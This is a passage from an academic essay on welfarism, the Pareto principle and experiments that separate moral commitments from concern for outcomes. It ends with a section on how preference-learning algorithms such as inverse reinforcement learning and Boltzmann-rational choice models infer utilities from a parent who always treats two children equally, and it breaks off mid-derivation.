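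Sen rejects this last implication. Suppose a poor man has a utility of 4 and a rich man has 10. A government could change their utilities to 8 and 7 by taxing the rich man and giving the money to the poor man. Suppose it could also get 8 and 7 by letting the poor man, who is a sadist, torture the rich man. Welfarists have to call the two policies equally good, because they may not consider where the utility came from. They may not consider rights, liberty or promises either, except through their effects on utility. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, object that utilitarians, who also add the utilities together, have no more interest in separate persons than someone studying national petrol consumption has in separate tanks.

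The political theorist Robert Goodin replied that people's reasons for wanting something are still information about their utility. A welfarist could therefore try to define utility so that the pleasure of torturing someone does not count. But this would require a rule for what to leave out, and that rule might also exclude the mother's commitment.

### The liberal paradox

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) tested the weak Pareto principle, one of the weakest conditions that welfarists accept. Under this principle, x is better than y if everyone prefers x to y. The principle makes other information unnecessary only when everyone agrees.

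In Sen's example, two people, Prude and Lewd, have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would hate to read it but would hate it even more if Lewd enjoyed it. Lewd would like to read it but would be even more pleased to see Prude shocked by it.

| | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads it | 1st | 3rd |
| Prude reads it | 2nd | 1st |
| Lewd reads it | 3rd | 2nd |

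Sen assumes that people have a right to decide what they themselves read. Lewd would rather read the book than have nobody read it, so "Lewd reads it" is better than "nobody reads it". Prude would rather not read it, so "nobody reads it" is better than "Prude reads it". But both prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so by the Pareto principle "Prude reads it" is better. Each outcome is worse than one of the others, so none is best.

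Sen concluded that the Pareto principle is unacceptable as a universal rule. The philosopher Allan Gibbard answered that people can waive their rights. If Prude and Lewd both prefer that Prude read the book, they can sign a contract to that effect, and it seems illiberal to stop them.

Sen replied that such a contract would be hard to enforce, since Lewd could not be sure that Prude was really reading. He also suggested that one of them might refuse to sign on principle. Lewd might think that people should choose their own books, and turn down the deal even though he would enjoy the result.

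Chang points out that this refusal changes the problem. If Lewd's convictions count among his preferences, he now prefers reading the book himself, so he and Prude no longer agree and the Pareto principle does not apply. Sen can maintain that a conflict exists only by taking "utility" to mean happiness, or a person's own idea of their well-being, because in that sense both would have more utility if Prude read the book.

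Chang thinks the Pareto principle loses its moral force when the people who are supposed to benefit would rather not. This seems right, because an official who imposed the contract to make Lewd happier would be overriding his considered decision for his own good. But if the principle is about what people prefer all things considered, following it does not necessarily promote anyone's welfare.

### Kaplow and Shavell's theorem

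Sen gave up the Pareto principle to make room for rights. Kaplow and Shavell (2001) prove in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* that anyone who judges policies partly by something other than people's utilities will sometimes rank one state above another even though everyone strictly prefers the second. Rather than give up the principle, they conclude that a person who accepts it cannot give any weight to fairness for its own sake.

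The proof is short. Let F be a method that gives each state a score.

1. If F is not welfarist, there are two states, x and y, in which everyone has the same utility but which get different scores. Say F(x) > F(y).
2. Take some good that everyone wants more of, and add a small amount ε of it for each person in y. Call the new state y′. Everyone has more utility in y′ than in x.
3. If F is continuous in this good, a small enough ε changes the score of y only slightly, so F(x) > F(y′).
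4. F therefore ranks x above y′, although everyone prefers y′.

A parent might, for example, score each split of piano lessons by adding up both children's welfare and subtracting 2 if they get different numbers of lessons. If five lessons each would give both children a welfare of 6, that split scores 12. If eight lessons for Ann and two for Ben would also leave both at 6, because Ben would rather play football, that split scores 10. If each child also got an ice cream worth 0.5 to them, the unequal split would score 11. The parent would still choose five lessons each, although both children would be better off with the unequal split and the ice cream.

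One way to avoid the theorem is to reject continuity. Chang proposes that the Pareto principle should take priority over other principles of fairness, so that fairness matters only when people's preferences conflict. The parent would then choose equal lessons when the children's welfare is exactly the same either way, but would switch if the unequal split came with even a tiny amount of ice cream.

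Kaplow and Shavell find it odd that a trivial change decides whether fairness matters. Suppose everyone is better off under law Y than under law Z, though one person is better off by only a penny. Law X is the same as Y except that it leaves this person a penny worse off than Z does. On Chang's view, fairness is relevant when choosing between X and Z but not between Y and Z. Chang replies that the two choices differ in kind, since X makes one person worse off than under Z to benefit others, while Y makes no one worse off.

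That reply is reasonable, but giving the Pareto principle priority leaves fairness with less to do than one might expect. Suppose the parent ranks unequal splits by the children's total welfare and compares three options:

- equal lessons, with welfare of 6 for Ann and 6 for Ben;
- unequal lessons, with 6.1 and 6.1;
- unequal lessons, with 9 and 3.5.

The second option beats the first because both children are better off. The third beats the second because its total is higher (12.5 to 12.2). If the parent's ranking is transitive, the third must also beat the first, even though it leaves Ben much worse off and fairness was supposed to protect him. Fairness can then only break exact ties in total welfare. To give it more influence, the parent would have to give up transitivity, rank the unequal splits in a less regular way, or let the ranking of two options depend on what else is available.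 Chang accepts that his approach violates some conditions social choice theorists often impose, but argues that they are too strict.

Marc Fleurbaey, Bertil Tungodden and Chang later objected that the theorem covers only one society at a time. One society might maximise total welfare while another favours its poorest members, and the reason for the difference might have nothing to do with welfare. Ruling this out would require further assumptions. In their 2004 reply, Kaplow and Shavell agree but call the point irrelevant, because people who believe that punishment should fit the crime want their own society to act on that belief and would not be satisfied if every society were welfarist in its own way.

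### What "utility" means in the theorem

The theorem is valid whatever "utility" measures, but the case for welfarism depends on what it measures. Kaplow and Shavell sometimes write that a fair policy can make everyone worse off, and sometimes that everyone prefers the alternative. They assume that people fully understand how each situation affects them, but a parent who understands this can still prefer an option that is worse for him or her.

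If utility means welfare, the theorem shows that someone with a non-welfare commitment must sometimes choose an option that is worse for everyone's welfare. Some people will see this as a good reason to drop the commitment. But people who keep a burdensome promise already know that doing so can leave someone worse off, and the theorem adds only that in some possible cases everyone is worse off. The Pareto principle is also less compelling on this reading, because people may not want the welfare they would gain.

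If utility means total evaluation, the Pareto principle is much harder to reject. In the piano example, however, the parent also has preferences. If the parent prefers equal lessons, even without the ice cream, then not everyone prefers the alternative, and the parent can choose equal lessons without violating the principle. The principle rules out the fair option only when nobody involved cares enough about fairness to prefer it. But this version of the theorem supports a method that responds to everything people value, including their commitments, rather than one that responds only to how well their lives go.

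Kaplow and Shavell count such commitments as part of welfare, calling them "tastes for fairness". If people dislike a tax that treats similar families differently, the unequal treatment lowers their utility, just as losing something they enjoy would. On this view, a planner should give fairness exactly as much weight as the people affected give it, and none if they don't care about it.

Chang objects that a planner who follows this advice would have to base policy partly on opinion polls. Kaplow and Shavell think it is a mistake to value fairness for its own sake, yet their planner would sometimes have to make some people poorer to satisfy others who make that mistake. This is consistent, since someone can think a belief is false and still count the satisfaction of people who hold it. But treating the commitment as a source of satisfaction misdescribes it. If a woman thinks a tax is unjust,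 her reason is not that it upsets her, and she would not consider the problem solved if a pill stopped everyone from minding.

### Ethical and subjective preferences

In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, Harsanyi (1955) distinguished people's subjective preferences from their ethical ones. In a later essay, included in a collection edited by Sen and Williams, he called them personal and moral preferences. Personal preferences guide everyday behaviour. They need not be selfish, but most people give more weight to themselves, their families and their friends than to strangers. Moral preferences are those people have when they make themselves think impartially, which Harsanyi thought they might do very rarely.

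People can find their moral preferences by asking which society they would choose if they had an equal chance of ending up in anyone's position. Suppose one society gives its two members utilities of 10 and 2, and another gives them 7 and 6. The person who would get 10 in the first and 7 in the second has a personal preference for the first. But with an equal chance of either position, their expected utility would be 6 in the first society and 6.5 in the second, so they have a moral preference for the second.

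Harsanyi includes only personal preferences in this calculation. Moral preferences are its result, so he does not add anyone's opinion about what is right to the total.

The parent's commitment to equal treatment does not fit easily into either category. The parent would call it a moral view, but Harsanyi defines a moral preference as one that gives everyone's interests the same weight. A parent who did that would give Ann all the lessons. Since the commitment guides the parent's everyday behaviour, it seems to count as a personal preference. If so, a planner who follows Harsanyi would include it in the parent's utility.

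Harsanyi excluded personal preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He thought that morality rests on goodwill towards others, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help them hurt another. He also counted only informed and carefully reasoned preferences.

Sen and Williams think these exclusions could go much further than Harsanyi intended. Many utilitarians believe other moral views rest on confused thinking. If preferences based on confused thinking do not count, no preference that depends on a non-utilitarian moral view would count, including the parent's.

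### Counting some people twice

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a different division. Personal preferences, in his sense, are for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, and external preferences are for how these go to other people. A white applicant to a law school that excludes black students may favour the policy because it improves his own chances, a personal preference, or because he despises black people, an external one. Dworkin also counted preferences that arise from affection for other people as external, whereas Harsanyi originally counted them as personal.

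Dworkin thought that utilitarians should ignore external preferences. Utilitarianism is attractive because it treats everyone's wishes alike, but if external preferences count, how well people do depends partly on how much others like or respect them. He called this a form of double counting.

Suppose a planner can give a good to A, raising A's welfare by 10 units, or to B, raising B's welfare by 9. Two onlookers, who are unaffected either way, think B has the better claim. The planner counts each onlooker's commitment as 1 unit of welfare.

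| | A gets the good | B gets the good |
|---|---|---|
| A's gain | 10 | 0 |
| B's gain | 0 | 9 |
| First onlooker's commitment | 0 | 1 |
| Second onlooker's commitment | 0 | 1 |
| Planner's total | 10 | 11 |
| Actual gain in welfare | 10 | 9 |

The planner gives the good to B and reports a gain of 11, although people's welfare has risen by only 9 and would have risen by 10 if A had received the good. The result also depends on the arbitrary score given to each commitment. If the planner scored each one as 0.4, A would get the good, by 10 to 9.8. With a hundred onlookers at 1 unit each, B would get it even if it would raise A's welfare by 100.

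Another legal philosopher, H. L. A. Hart, replied that leaving out the onlookers would be undercounting, because a planner who ignores some of their preferences does not treat them as equals. Dworkin later said that he meant "double counting" as a summary of his argument, not as the argument itself.

Whether the planner counts anyone twice depends on the onlookers' reasons. If they favour B because of what B would gain, the planner has counted that gain twice, since the 9 already includes it. If they favour B because someone had promised B the good, the planner has treated their belief about a promise as a benefit to them, which is a different error from double counting. And if the onlookers feel sympathy for B and would be happier to see B get the good, their own lives may go better, so the planner would be right to add something for them. The mistake in the example is to add 2 units for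 people whose welfare does not change.

The same arithmetic is much more troubling when the onlookers are prejudiced. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a large majority that finds the mere presence of a small minority disagreeable. If enough people object, a utilitarian calculation may favour removing the minority. R. M. Hare, who defended utilitarianism, thought that real prejudices were never intense enough to produce this result. But as Chang points out, even mild prejudices can produce it if there are enough prejudiced people and few enough victims.

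Dworkin's rule can also exclude too much. He would ignore even an ascetic's wish to consume less so that others can have more. Chang extends this objection to people who recycle because they think it right. A planner who ignored their moral reasons would see their recycling only as wasted time, and so would have some reason to make them stop. Chang would therefore count people's moral preferences about how to live their own lives, but not those about how others should live.

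In the piano lessons example, the parent's commitment, "I should treat my children equally," fits both categories. It passed Overvold's self-regarding test because it is about the parent's own conduct. But acting on it also determines what Ann and Ben get, which makes it an external preference in Dworkin's sense.

### Honouring commitments without calling them welfare

Many people care more about their commitments than about their own comfort. A planner who leaves these commitments out may seem to disregard what matters most to them.

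In *What is the general Welfare?*, Manski (2025) argues that economists should count commitments as part of welfare. He disputes Sen's reading of individual utility as a self-centred kind of happiness, and says the basic economic concept of utility places no restrictions on what people try to maximise. Someone's utility can depend on justice or equality, or even on keeping others down. Manski calls a method "personalist" if it depends only on utilities in this wide sense. He quotes the economists Ernst Fehr and Gary Charness, who think that a discipline committed to respecting people's preferences should respect preferences of this kind too. He also quotes Fleurbaey's explanation that economists usually ignore altruism and jealousy so that people's shares don't depend on who happens to be loved or hated.

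Manski's own model shows what can follow from including such preferences. A planner can offer a useful option, say a medicine, to a fraction φ of the population. Let g be the average benefit to a person who gets the offer, α the value people place on making the medicine more widely available, and β the value they place on everyone having the same opportunities. Compared with offering it to nobody, average utility changes by

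(g + α)φ − βφ(1 − φ).

The last term is zero if everyone or nobody gets the offer and largest if half the population does. With g = 2, α = 0 and β = 5, offering the medicine to half the population changes average utility by 1 − 1.25 = −0.25. If there is only enough medicine for half the population, the planner should therefore withhold it from everyone. If there is enough for 80 percent, offering it to that many changes average utility by 1.6 − 0.8 = 0.8, so the planner should offer as much as possible.

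If inequality distresses people, withholding the medicine may improve their lives on balance. But if they only think unequal access is wrong, the planner has denied patients a treatment that would have helped them and made nobody better off. Withholding the medicine raises average utility in Manski's sense in both cases, so this measure cannot distinguish them.

Choices cannot easily distinguish a commitment to equality from self-interest. Manski proves that, under certain conditions, people who choose rationally within a given policy act as if they were self-centred, even if they care about equality. A patient who objects to unequal access to a medicine may still take it, because one refusal would have practically no effect on inequality across the population. Manski therefore recommends surveys with hypothetical choices.

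Using "utility" in Manski's wide sense answers only part of Sen's objection. On that definition, liberty and fair treatment still matter only to the extent that people want them, and Sen and Williams point out that people under an oppressive regime may not have the courage to want freedom.

A planner can respect commitments without adding them to welfare. As Sen and Williams argue, valuing people's ability to choose is different from valuing whatever they choose. The planner in the example could record that A would gain 10 and B would gain 9, and separately that both onlookers favour B. If the good belongs to a club and the onlookers are members, the planner might treat their views as votes and give the good to B, though the gain in welfare would still be 9.

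Votes, like welfare totals, can favour whoever is popular, because a ballot cannot separate what voters want for themselves from what they want for others. This is one reason Dworkin defended individual rights.

The planner could also treat the onlookers' view as a statement about B's claim, and check whether it is true. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that, when interests conflict, we should compare the reasons behind them rather than how strongly people feel. On his view, a planner can accept that satisfying a preference would be good for someone and still refuse to act on it, on the grounds that it gives that person no claim on everyone else. If the onlookers favour B because of a promise, the planner should find out whether anyone made it, because B's claim depends on the promise and not on the number of onlookers.

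## Experiments that separate commitments from concern for results

A planner who wants to record commitments separately from gains in welfare must be able to tell the two apart. Checking whether people choose consistently does not help much, because most generous people choose consistently whatever their motives.

### Consistent giving

In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) asked 176 economics students to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous other student. Tokens converted to points, and each point was worth ten cents. In one question, a student had 60 tokens, each worth one point if kept and two points if passed on. Across the questions, giving the other person one more point cost the giver between a quarter of a point and four points. Most students answered eight questions, and 34 answered eleven. The researchers then picked one question at random and paid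 out that division.

Andreoni and Miller treated the two people's payoffs as two goods and tested whether the choices satisfied GARP, the consistency condition in Afriat's theorem, and its stricter variants. Eighteen students violated at least one condition, but shrinking their budgets by 5 percent would have removed the violations for all but three. The test was fairly demanding, since 78 percent of simulated people who chose at random violated the conditions with eight questions and 95 percent did with eleven.

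Many students also fitted a very simple utility function, either exactly or roughly.

| What the student did | Utility function | Exact fit | Exact or closest fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept everything | Own payoff | 23% | 47% |
| Made the payoffs equal | The smaller of the two payoffs | 14% | 30% |
| Gave tokens to whoever gained more from them | The sum of the payoffs | 6% | 22% |

Andreoni and Miller conclude that altruism is rational, in the sense that a well-behaved utility function can describe it. But the function for students who equalized payoffs has the same form as V, the function that fitted the parent who bought equal numbers of piano lessons, and is just as uninformative about motives.

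Even a student who ignored the payoffs could pass the test. A student who always gave away half the tokens, whatever they were worth, would choose exactly like someone who maximises the product of the two payoffs. With the 60 tokens above, a student who keeps x tokens gets a product of x × 2(60 − x), which is highest at x = 30.

### Decisions that may never take effect

Chen and Schonger (2022), in *Social preferences or sacred values?*, looked for motives that philosophers call deontological, in which a person cares about the decision itself and not only about its consequences. Their example is Kant's claim that you must not lie even to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding.

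1. A person receives some money and decides how much of it, d, to give to a charity.
2. The person writes the amount on a sheet of paper and seals it in an envelope.
3. The researchers spin a wheel. With probability q they open the envelope and carry out the decision. Otherwise they shred the envelope unopened, and the charity gets a preset amount.
4. Different people face different values of q, which they know before they decide.

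Someone who cares only about results, and maximises expected utility, chooses d to maximise

q × u(result of giving d) + (1 − q) × u(preset result).

The second part does not depend on d, and q only scales the first part, so the same donation is best at every q above zero. This holds for both selfish people and altruists.

A person who cares only about duty also gives the same amount at every q, because the chance that someone will open the envelope does not change what duty requires. Chen and Schonger model such a person as doing what duty requires first, and considering results only to choose between options that duty permits.

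People who care about both behave differently. Suppose a woman with 20 francs thinks she ought to give 10 but would also like to keep the money. She maximises

q(20 − d) − (10 − d)²/8,

where the second term is the importance she attaches to falling short of her duty. She gives 10 − 4q francs.

| Chance that the decision takes effect | A man who cares only about results | A man who cares only about duty | The woman who cares about both |
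|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| ½ | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| ¼ | 3 | 10 | 9 |

As q falls, the expected cost of writing down a large donation falls too, but her duty matters to her as much as before, so she writes down a larger amount.

Many people violate expected utility theory for reasons unrelated to duty, so if donations changed with q, a critic could attribute the change to those violations. Chen and Schonger therefore rely on a weaker assumption, first-order stochastic dominance. One lottery dominates another if, for every outcome z, it gives at least as high a chance of an outcome the person ranks at least as high as z. They assume that people never prefer a lottery to one that dominates it, and strictly prefer the dominating lottery when at least one of these chances is strictly higher.

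Suppose someone who cares only about results chooses to give 3 rather than 10 when q is ½. They must rank the result of giving 3 at least as high as the result of giving 10, since otherwise writing 10 would have given them a better lottery. The lottery with 3 in the envelope therefore also dominates the one with 10 when q is ¼, or any other probability. Cumulative prospect theory, which psychologists developed to describe how people choose under risk, drops the independence axiom but keeps the assumption that people don't choose dominated lotteries.

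The mother who would rather toss a coin to decide which child gets a treat violates dominance. She is indifferent about which child gets it, so every lottery between the children dominates every other, yet she strictly prefers a fair one. Chen and Schonger (2022) give an example with this structure in *Supplementary Materials for Social preferences or sacred values?* A donor who cares about fair chances could likewise change their donation as q changes without feeling any duty about the decision itself.

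Varying the preset amount helps to detect one such donor, who wants the charity to receive a particular amount on average. Suppose a donor with 20 francs wants that average to be 5. If q is ¾ and the preset amount is zero, the donor has to give 6.67. If the preset amount is the whole 20, the shredded envelopes already bring the charity 5 on average, so the donor gives nothing. The donor would give 5 if q were 1, so lowering q to ¾ raises the donation when the preset amount is zero and lowers it when the preset amount is 20.

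In Zurich, 264 people made such decisions, usually about 20 francs, with Doctors Without Borders as the charity. The table gives the average share they donated.

| Chance that the decision takes effect | Preset donation of zero | Preset donation of the whole sum |
|---|---|---|
| 15/16 | 28% | 20% |
| 3/16 | 40% | 34% |

Donations were higher at the lower probability in both columns, which is not what a donor with a target for the charity's expected income would do. But the evidence is weak, because shredding the envelopes destroyed most of the data, leaving averages from only 71 people, and the effect of the probability was statistically significant only at the 10 percent level.

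Chen and Schonger also ran a larger online experiment, in which 902 people divided 50 cents between themselves and the Red Cross. The average donation rose from 18 percent when the decision was certain to take effect to 27 percent when the chance was 1 percent. This time the effect was significant at the 5 percent level. But the researchers saw every decision, so participants could look generous to them at almost no cost when the decision was unlikely to take effect. An audience can also reverse the pattern. In an experiment by James Andreoni and Douglas Bernheim, the recipients were in the room, and people gave more as the chance their decision would count went up.

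In the Zurich experiment nobody else could see a shredded decision, but the person who made it still knew what it was. Someone who likes to think of herself as generous would give more when q is low, because her generosity is less likely to cost her anything. Chen and Schonger distinguish this concern for self-image from duty, but their results fit either. They have better evidence that people still think carefully when a decision probably won't count, since participants took about as long to decide at low probabilities as at high ones.

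Neither pure type changes its donation as q changes, so the test cannot distinguish between them. It also fails to detect mixed motives in anyone whose duty and preferred result both call for the same donation. A parent who thinks that five piano lessons each is both right and best for the children would make that choice at any probability. Since each participant saw only one value of q, Chen and Schonger can infer that some people have mixed motives, but not how many people act from duty alone.

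If they are right about mixed motives, many other experiments exaggerate how much people will sacrifice for a principle, because economists often ask participants for several decisions and carry out only one at random, as Andreoni and Miller did. Some of the parents in Malawi might also have split their lottery tickets less evenly if they had made a single decision that was certain to count.

### Avoiding the request

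Letting people avoid a situation is another way to learn about their motives. Lazear, Malmendier and Weber let people choose whether to enter a game in which they could share money with someone else. Some people who share when put in such a game will give up money to stay out of it.

Suppose a man can take 10 dollars and leave, or enter a game in which he can divide 11 dollars with someone else. If he knows he would feel obliged to give away 3, he would keep only 8, so he does better to leave. A selfish man enters and keeps all 11. If the game offers only 9 dollars, only someone who positively wants to share has a reason to enter. Lazear and colleagues found roughly this pattern. Subsidies for entering attracted mainly the least generous people, while a cost of entry kept many people out, but those who still entered shared generously.

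In *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) applied the same idea to door-to-door fund-raising. In 2008 their solicitors approached 7,668 households near Chicago on behalf of either a well-known local children's hospital or an unfamiliar charity from another state. Some households got no warning. Others found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, announcing the hour of the visit, and some of these flyers had a box to tick if the household did not want to be disturbed.

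The plain flyer reduced the share of households that opened the door by 9 percent, from a base of 41 percent, and the flyer with the box reduced it by 23 percent. People who enjoy giving would be expected to make sure they were at home, or at least to send a cheque. The plain flyer did not reduce the number of gifts, but the flyer with the box reduced it by 28 percent for the hospital and by 40 percent for the other charity. Nearly all the lost gifts were of ten dollars or less. Only one household in the experiment gave by post or online, so it is unlikely that many people wanted to give but disliked talking to strangers.

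DellaVigna and colleagues then estimated what the visits did to people's welfare. They needed to know how much effort people would make to be at home or to stay away, so they also offered different payments for answering a survey at the door. In their model, a household that gives less than ten dollars to a solicitor's face suffers a cost for each missing dollar. For the hospital, they estimated this cost at 3.75 dollars for someone who gives nothing. In a simplified form, the effect of an answered visit on a household that gives g dollars, up to ten, is

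a × ln((10.6 + g)/10.6) − g − 0.375(10 − g),

where a is how much the household cares about giving to the hospital. With a = 10, the household would give nothing if it felt no pressure. Once someone opens the door, it does best to give about 5.40, which leaves it about 3 dollars worse off than if nobody had called. Refusing would have left it 3.75 worse off.

Visits reduced welfare by an estimated 1.10 dollars per household contacted for the hospital and 0.44 dollars for the other charity, including households where no one was home. About half of the donors would rather have avoided the solicitor. The hospital raised only 24 cents per household after paying the solicitors, so each dollar raised would have to do about 4.60 dollars' worth of good to make up for the loss. Under other assumptions about how altruism varies between people, the estimated loss for the hospital ranged from 0.70 to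 1.33 dollars per household.

DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the unwilling gifts to social pressure, which seems plausible for a few dollars on a doorstep. But someone might also think "I ought to give if a children's hospital asks me" and stay away from the door to avoid the obligation. This person acts from a commitment. The money they give is a real cost to them, but the further penalty in the formula may not be, because people can think they have fallen short of a duty without their lives going worse. Still, avoidance shows that a gift is poor evidence of what the giver enjoys.

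### Estimating a Kantian motive

Kant also said that people should act on principles they could want everyone to follow. The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull turned a version of this idea into a utility function. As Chen and Schonger describe it, people give some weight to their own payoff and some to what would be best if everyone did the same. If k is the weight on the second consideration, a person maximises

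(1 − k) × (own payoff, given what the other person does) + k × (own payoff if both did what I do).

The two neighbours who must each decide whether to clear a shared path each face four possible outcomes, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 from best to worst. If the other neighbour clears the path, a Kantian gets 3 from helping and 4(1 − k) + 2k = 4 − 2k from staying at home. She therefore helps if k is more than ½, and the same condition applies if the other neighbour stays at home.

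An altruist who adds s times the neighbour's payoff to her own behaves in the same way. If the neighbour clears the path, the altruist values helping at 3 + 3s and staying at home at 4 + s, so she helps if s is more than ½. The condition is the same if the neighbour stays at home. An economist who watched people play only this game could not distinguish the two motives.

A different game can distinguish altruists from Kantians. Suppose one person can clear the path alone, a clear path is worth 3 to each neighbour, and anyone who helps clear it loses 1. If her neighbour is certain to clear it, an altruist stays at home, because by helping she would lose 1 and benefit nobody. A Kantian values helping at 2 and staying at home at 3(1 − k), since the path would stay blocked if everyone stayed at home. She therefore helps if k is more than ⅓, even though her help is useless.

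Alger and Boris van Leeuwen used several games, including prisoner's dilemmas, trust games and ultimatum games, to estimate both motives in the same people. They found large differences between people, and many participants seemed to combine a Kantian motive with a concern about how their own payoffs compared with others'. The quality of such an estimate depends on how well the formula describes people's motives and how well their beliefs are measured, because someone who helps may simply expect the neighbour to help too. The Kantian motive in the formula is also still a concern for payoffs, though only the ones that would follow if everyone acted alike, so it is not quite the motive of someone who keeps a promise whatever happens.

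Chen and Schonger's own estimates depend heavily on the choice of formula. They assumed that duty requires a particular donation and that people dislike departing from it in either direction. If people otherwise care only about their own money, the online data imply that duty requires giving about 25 percent. Chen and Schonger then replaced self-interest with Fehr and Schmidt's formula for the dislike of inequality. No standard values of its parameters could fit the data if results had any weight. They take this as a sign that people's motives were largely deontological. But donations changed with the probability, which would not have happened if results had no weight. It seems more likely that either the formula for duty or the formula for inequality is wrong.

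### How researchers ask

A person can also seem more or less principled depending on how researchers ask the question. Suppose they offer a woman a choice between money for herself and a donation that will save a life. They can ask about a single sum, say 100 euros, or about each sum on a list that runs from small to large. If she cares only about the money and the life, and would give up to 120 euros for the donation, she turns down 100 either way.

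The economists Roland Bénabou, Armin Falk, Luca Henkel and Jean Tirole showed that a single offer of money and a list of offers can give different measures of a person's generosity when she wants to look good, to others or to herself. Refusing a single offer of 100 shows only that she would turn down 100, while a list lets her show that she would turn down far more. They predicted that a weak concern for image would inflate generosity more with the single offer, and a strong one more with the list. They tested this with nearly 700 people, who chose between money and a donation of 350 euros, enough to save one life on average. When the economists made the decisions more visible and salient, the difference between the two methods reversed, as predicted.

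Their model also implies that people who care enough about their image may turn down every sum on the list. They look like strict Kantians, who would refuse at any price, but may only want to be seen that way.

### Values that people refuse to sell

In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) used brain imaging to study values that people would not trade for money. Their 43 participants chose one statement from each of 62 opposite pairs. The pairs ranged from "You are a Pepsi drinker" and its Coke equivalent to statements about believing in God or being willing to kill an innocent person. Before choosing, 32 of the participants read all the statements one at a time in a scanner.

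Afterwards the participants learned that they could sell their answers. For each one, they could name a price between 1 and 100 dollars or refuse to sell. If a roll of the dice was above their price, they earned the amount rolled and had to sign a document stating the opposite of their answer. Berns and colleagues counted a value as sacred if the participant refused to sell it.

On average, participants put 59 percent of their answers up for sale, mostly for a dollar. Ninety-six percent of sacred values were unchanged when participants answered again 6 to 14 months later. Participants said they had decided by right and wrong in 73 percent of the choices involving sacred values, compared with 28 percent of the others.

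In the scanner, statements about sacred values had produced more activity in the left temporoparietal junction, which was also more active when participants made choices they later said were based on right and wrong. These statements also produced more activity in part of the left prefrontal cortex that other researchers associate with recalling rules. Values that people put up for sale produced more activity in parts of the parietal cortex linked to weighing costs and benefits. Berns and colleagues conclude that people retrieve sacred values as rules rather than calculating their utility.

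The imaging supports this conclusion only weakly. The temporoparietal junction has other functions, such as helping people judge what others believe. The researchers also used participants' later explanations to identify it as a region for thinking about right and wrong, so the scans are not independent of what people say about themselves. *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, a later study of supporters of the militant group Lashkar-et-Taiba, found less activity in regions used for deliberate control when participants made decisions about sacred values. But as *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* notes, studies of people with such extreme views may not apply to others.

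The auction is also open to doubt, because refusing to sell cost participants little. They earned the average over all their answers, not the total, so a roll of 100 dollars added only about 1.60 dollars to their pay. Berns and colleagues reply that few people named prices close to 100 dollars, and infer that a higher limit would have made little difference. Even so, someone who turns down 1.60 dollars might accept 10,000. Participants also knew they would have to sign the document, so some may have refused to sell to look principled, like the people who turn down every price on a list.

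The table compares the methods by what researchers can learn from each and which motives remain mixed together.

| Method | What researchers can distinguish | What remains confounded |
|---|---|---|
| Testing gifts against GARP | Choices that fit some ranking of payoffs from choices that fit none | Every motive that leads to consistent choices, including duty, sympathy and a mechanical rule |
| Varying the chance that a decision takes effect | People moved by both results and the decision itself from people moved by only one of these | Pure concern for results and pure duty; duty and self-image |
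| Letting people avoid a request | People who want to give from people who give only because someone asks | Social pressure, guilt and a sense of duty to give when asked |
| Fitting a model to several games | A Kantian motive from altruism or a dislike of inequality, if the model is right | Motives and mistaken beliefs about what others will do |
| Comparing single offers with price lists, at different levels of visibility | Generosity that depends on image from generosity that does not | Duty and concern for results |
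| Paying people to disown values | Values that people will sell at the prices on offer from values they will not | Principle, a wish to look principled, and too low a price |

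## What a preference-learning algorithm infers from a committed chooser

Preference learning means estimating a reward or utility function from a record of people's choices so that an AI system can act on that function. Researchers can design an experiment to separate a commitment from a concern for results, but an AI system usually has only the record and a formula linking choices to utility. The system's inferences about a parent who always treats two children equally depend largely on that formula.

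### Learning a reward from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and learns which ones earn the most reward, a number its developers assign to what happens. For many tasks, such as driving considerately, nobody knows how to write down a suitable reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from how someone acts and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to revealed preference in economics. They add that whether the inferred reward matches an expert's motives matters if the machine is supposed to serve that person's values, but not if developers only want it to imitate the expert.

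The standard setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads to each next state, and a reward for every step. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state.

Developers can also show someone two courses of behaviour and ask which is better. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the common Bradley–Terry model, in which

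P(person prefers A to B) = exp(U(A)) / [exp(U(A)) + exp(U(B))].

The algorithm adjusts the reward function until the recorded answers are as probable as possible. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) treats demonstrations, corrections and emergency stops as comparisons too. A demonstration, for example, counts as preferred to the alternatives. In both papers the learned reward is a weighted sum of features that the developers supply, so if equality is not among the features, the algorithm cannot give it a weight of its own. (The people who compare an AI system's answers may also be applying written guidelines rather than their own preferences.)

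With more than two options, many algorithms use the Boltzmann choice rule. The probability of choosing option a is proportional to exp(βU(a)), or in full,

P(a) = exp(βU(a)) / [the sum of exp(βU(b)) over all available options b].

The number β measures how consistently the person chooses options with higher utility. The table shows the probability that the person chooses each of three options, which have utilities of 12, 8 and 4.

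| β | Utility 12 | Utility 8 | Utility 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.25 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 1 | 98% | 2% | under 0.1% |

If every utility doubles and β halves, the probabilities stay the same, so β means something only once the unit of utility is fixed.

### A parent who seems to choose at random

Suppose a parent can split ten lottery tickets for a tutoring session between Ann and Ben in only three ways: 10/0, 5/5 or 0/10. As in the earlier ticket example, the expected gains in total earnings are 12, 8 and 4. The parent always chooses 5/5.

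If the algorithm takes U to be the total gain, β is the only thing left to estimate. The probability of an equal split is

exp(8β) / [exp(12β) + exp(8β) + exp(4β)] = 1 / [exp(4β) + 1 + exp(−4β)].

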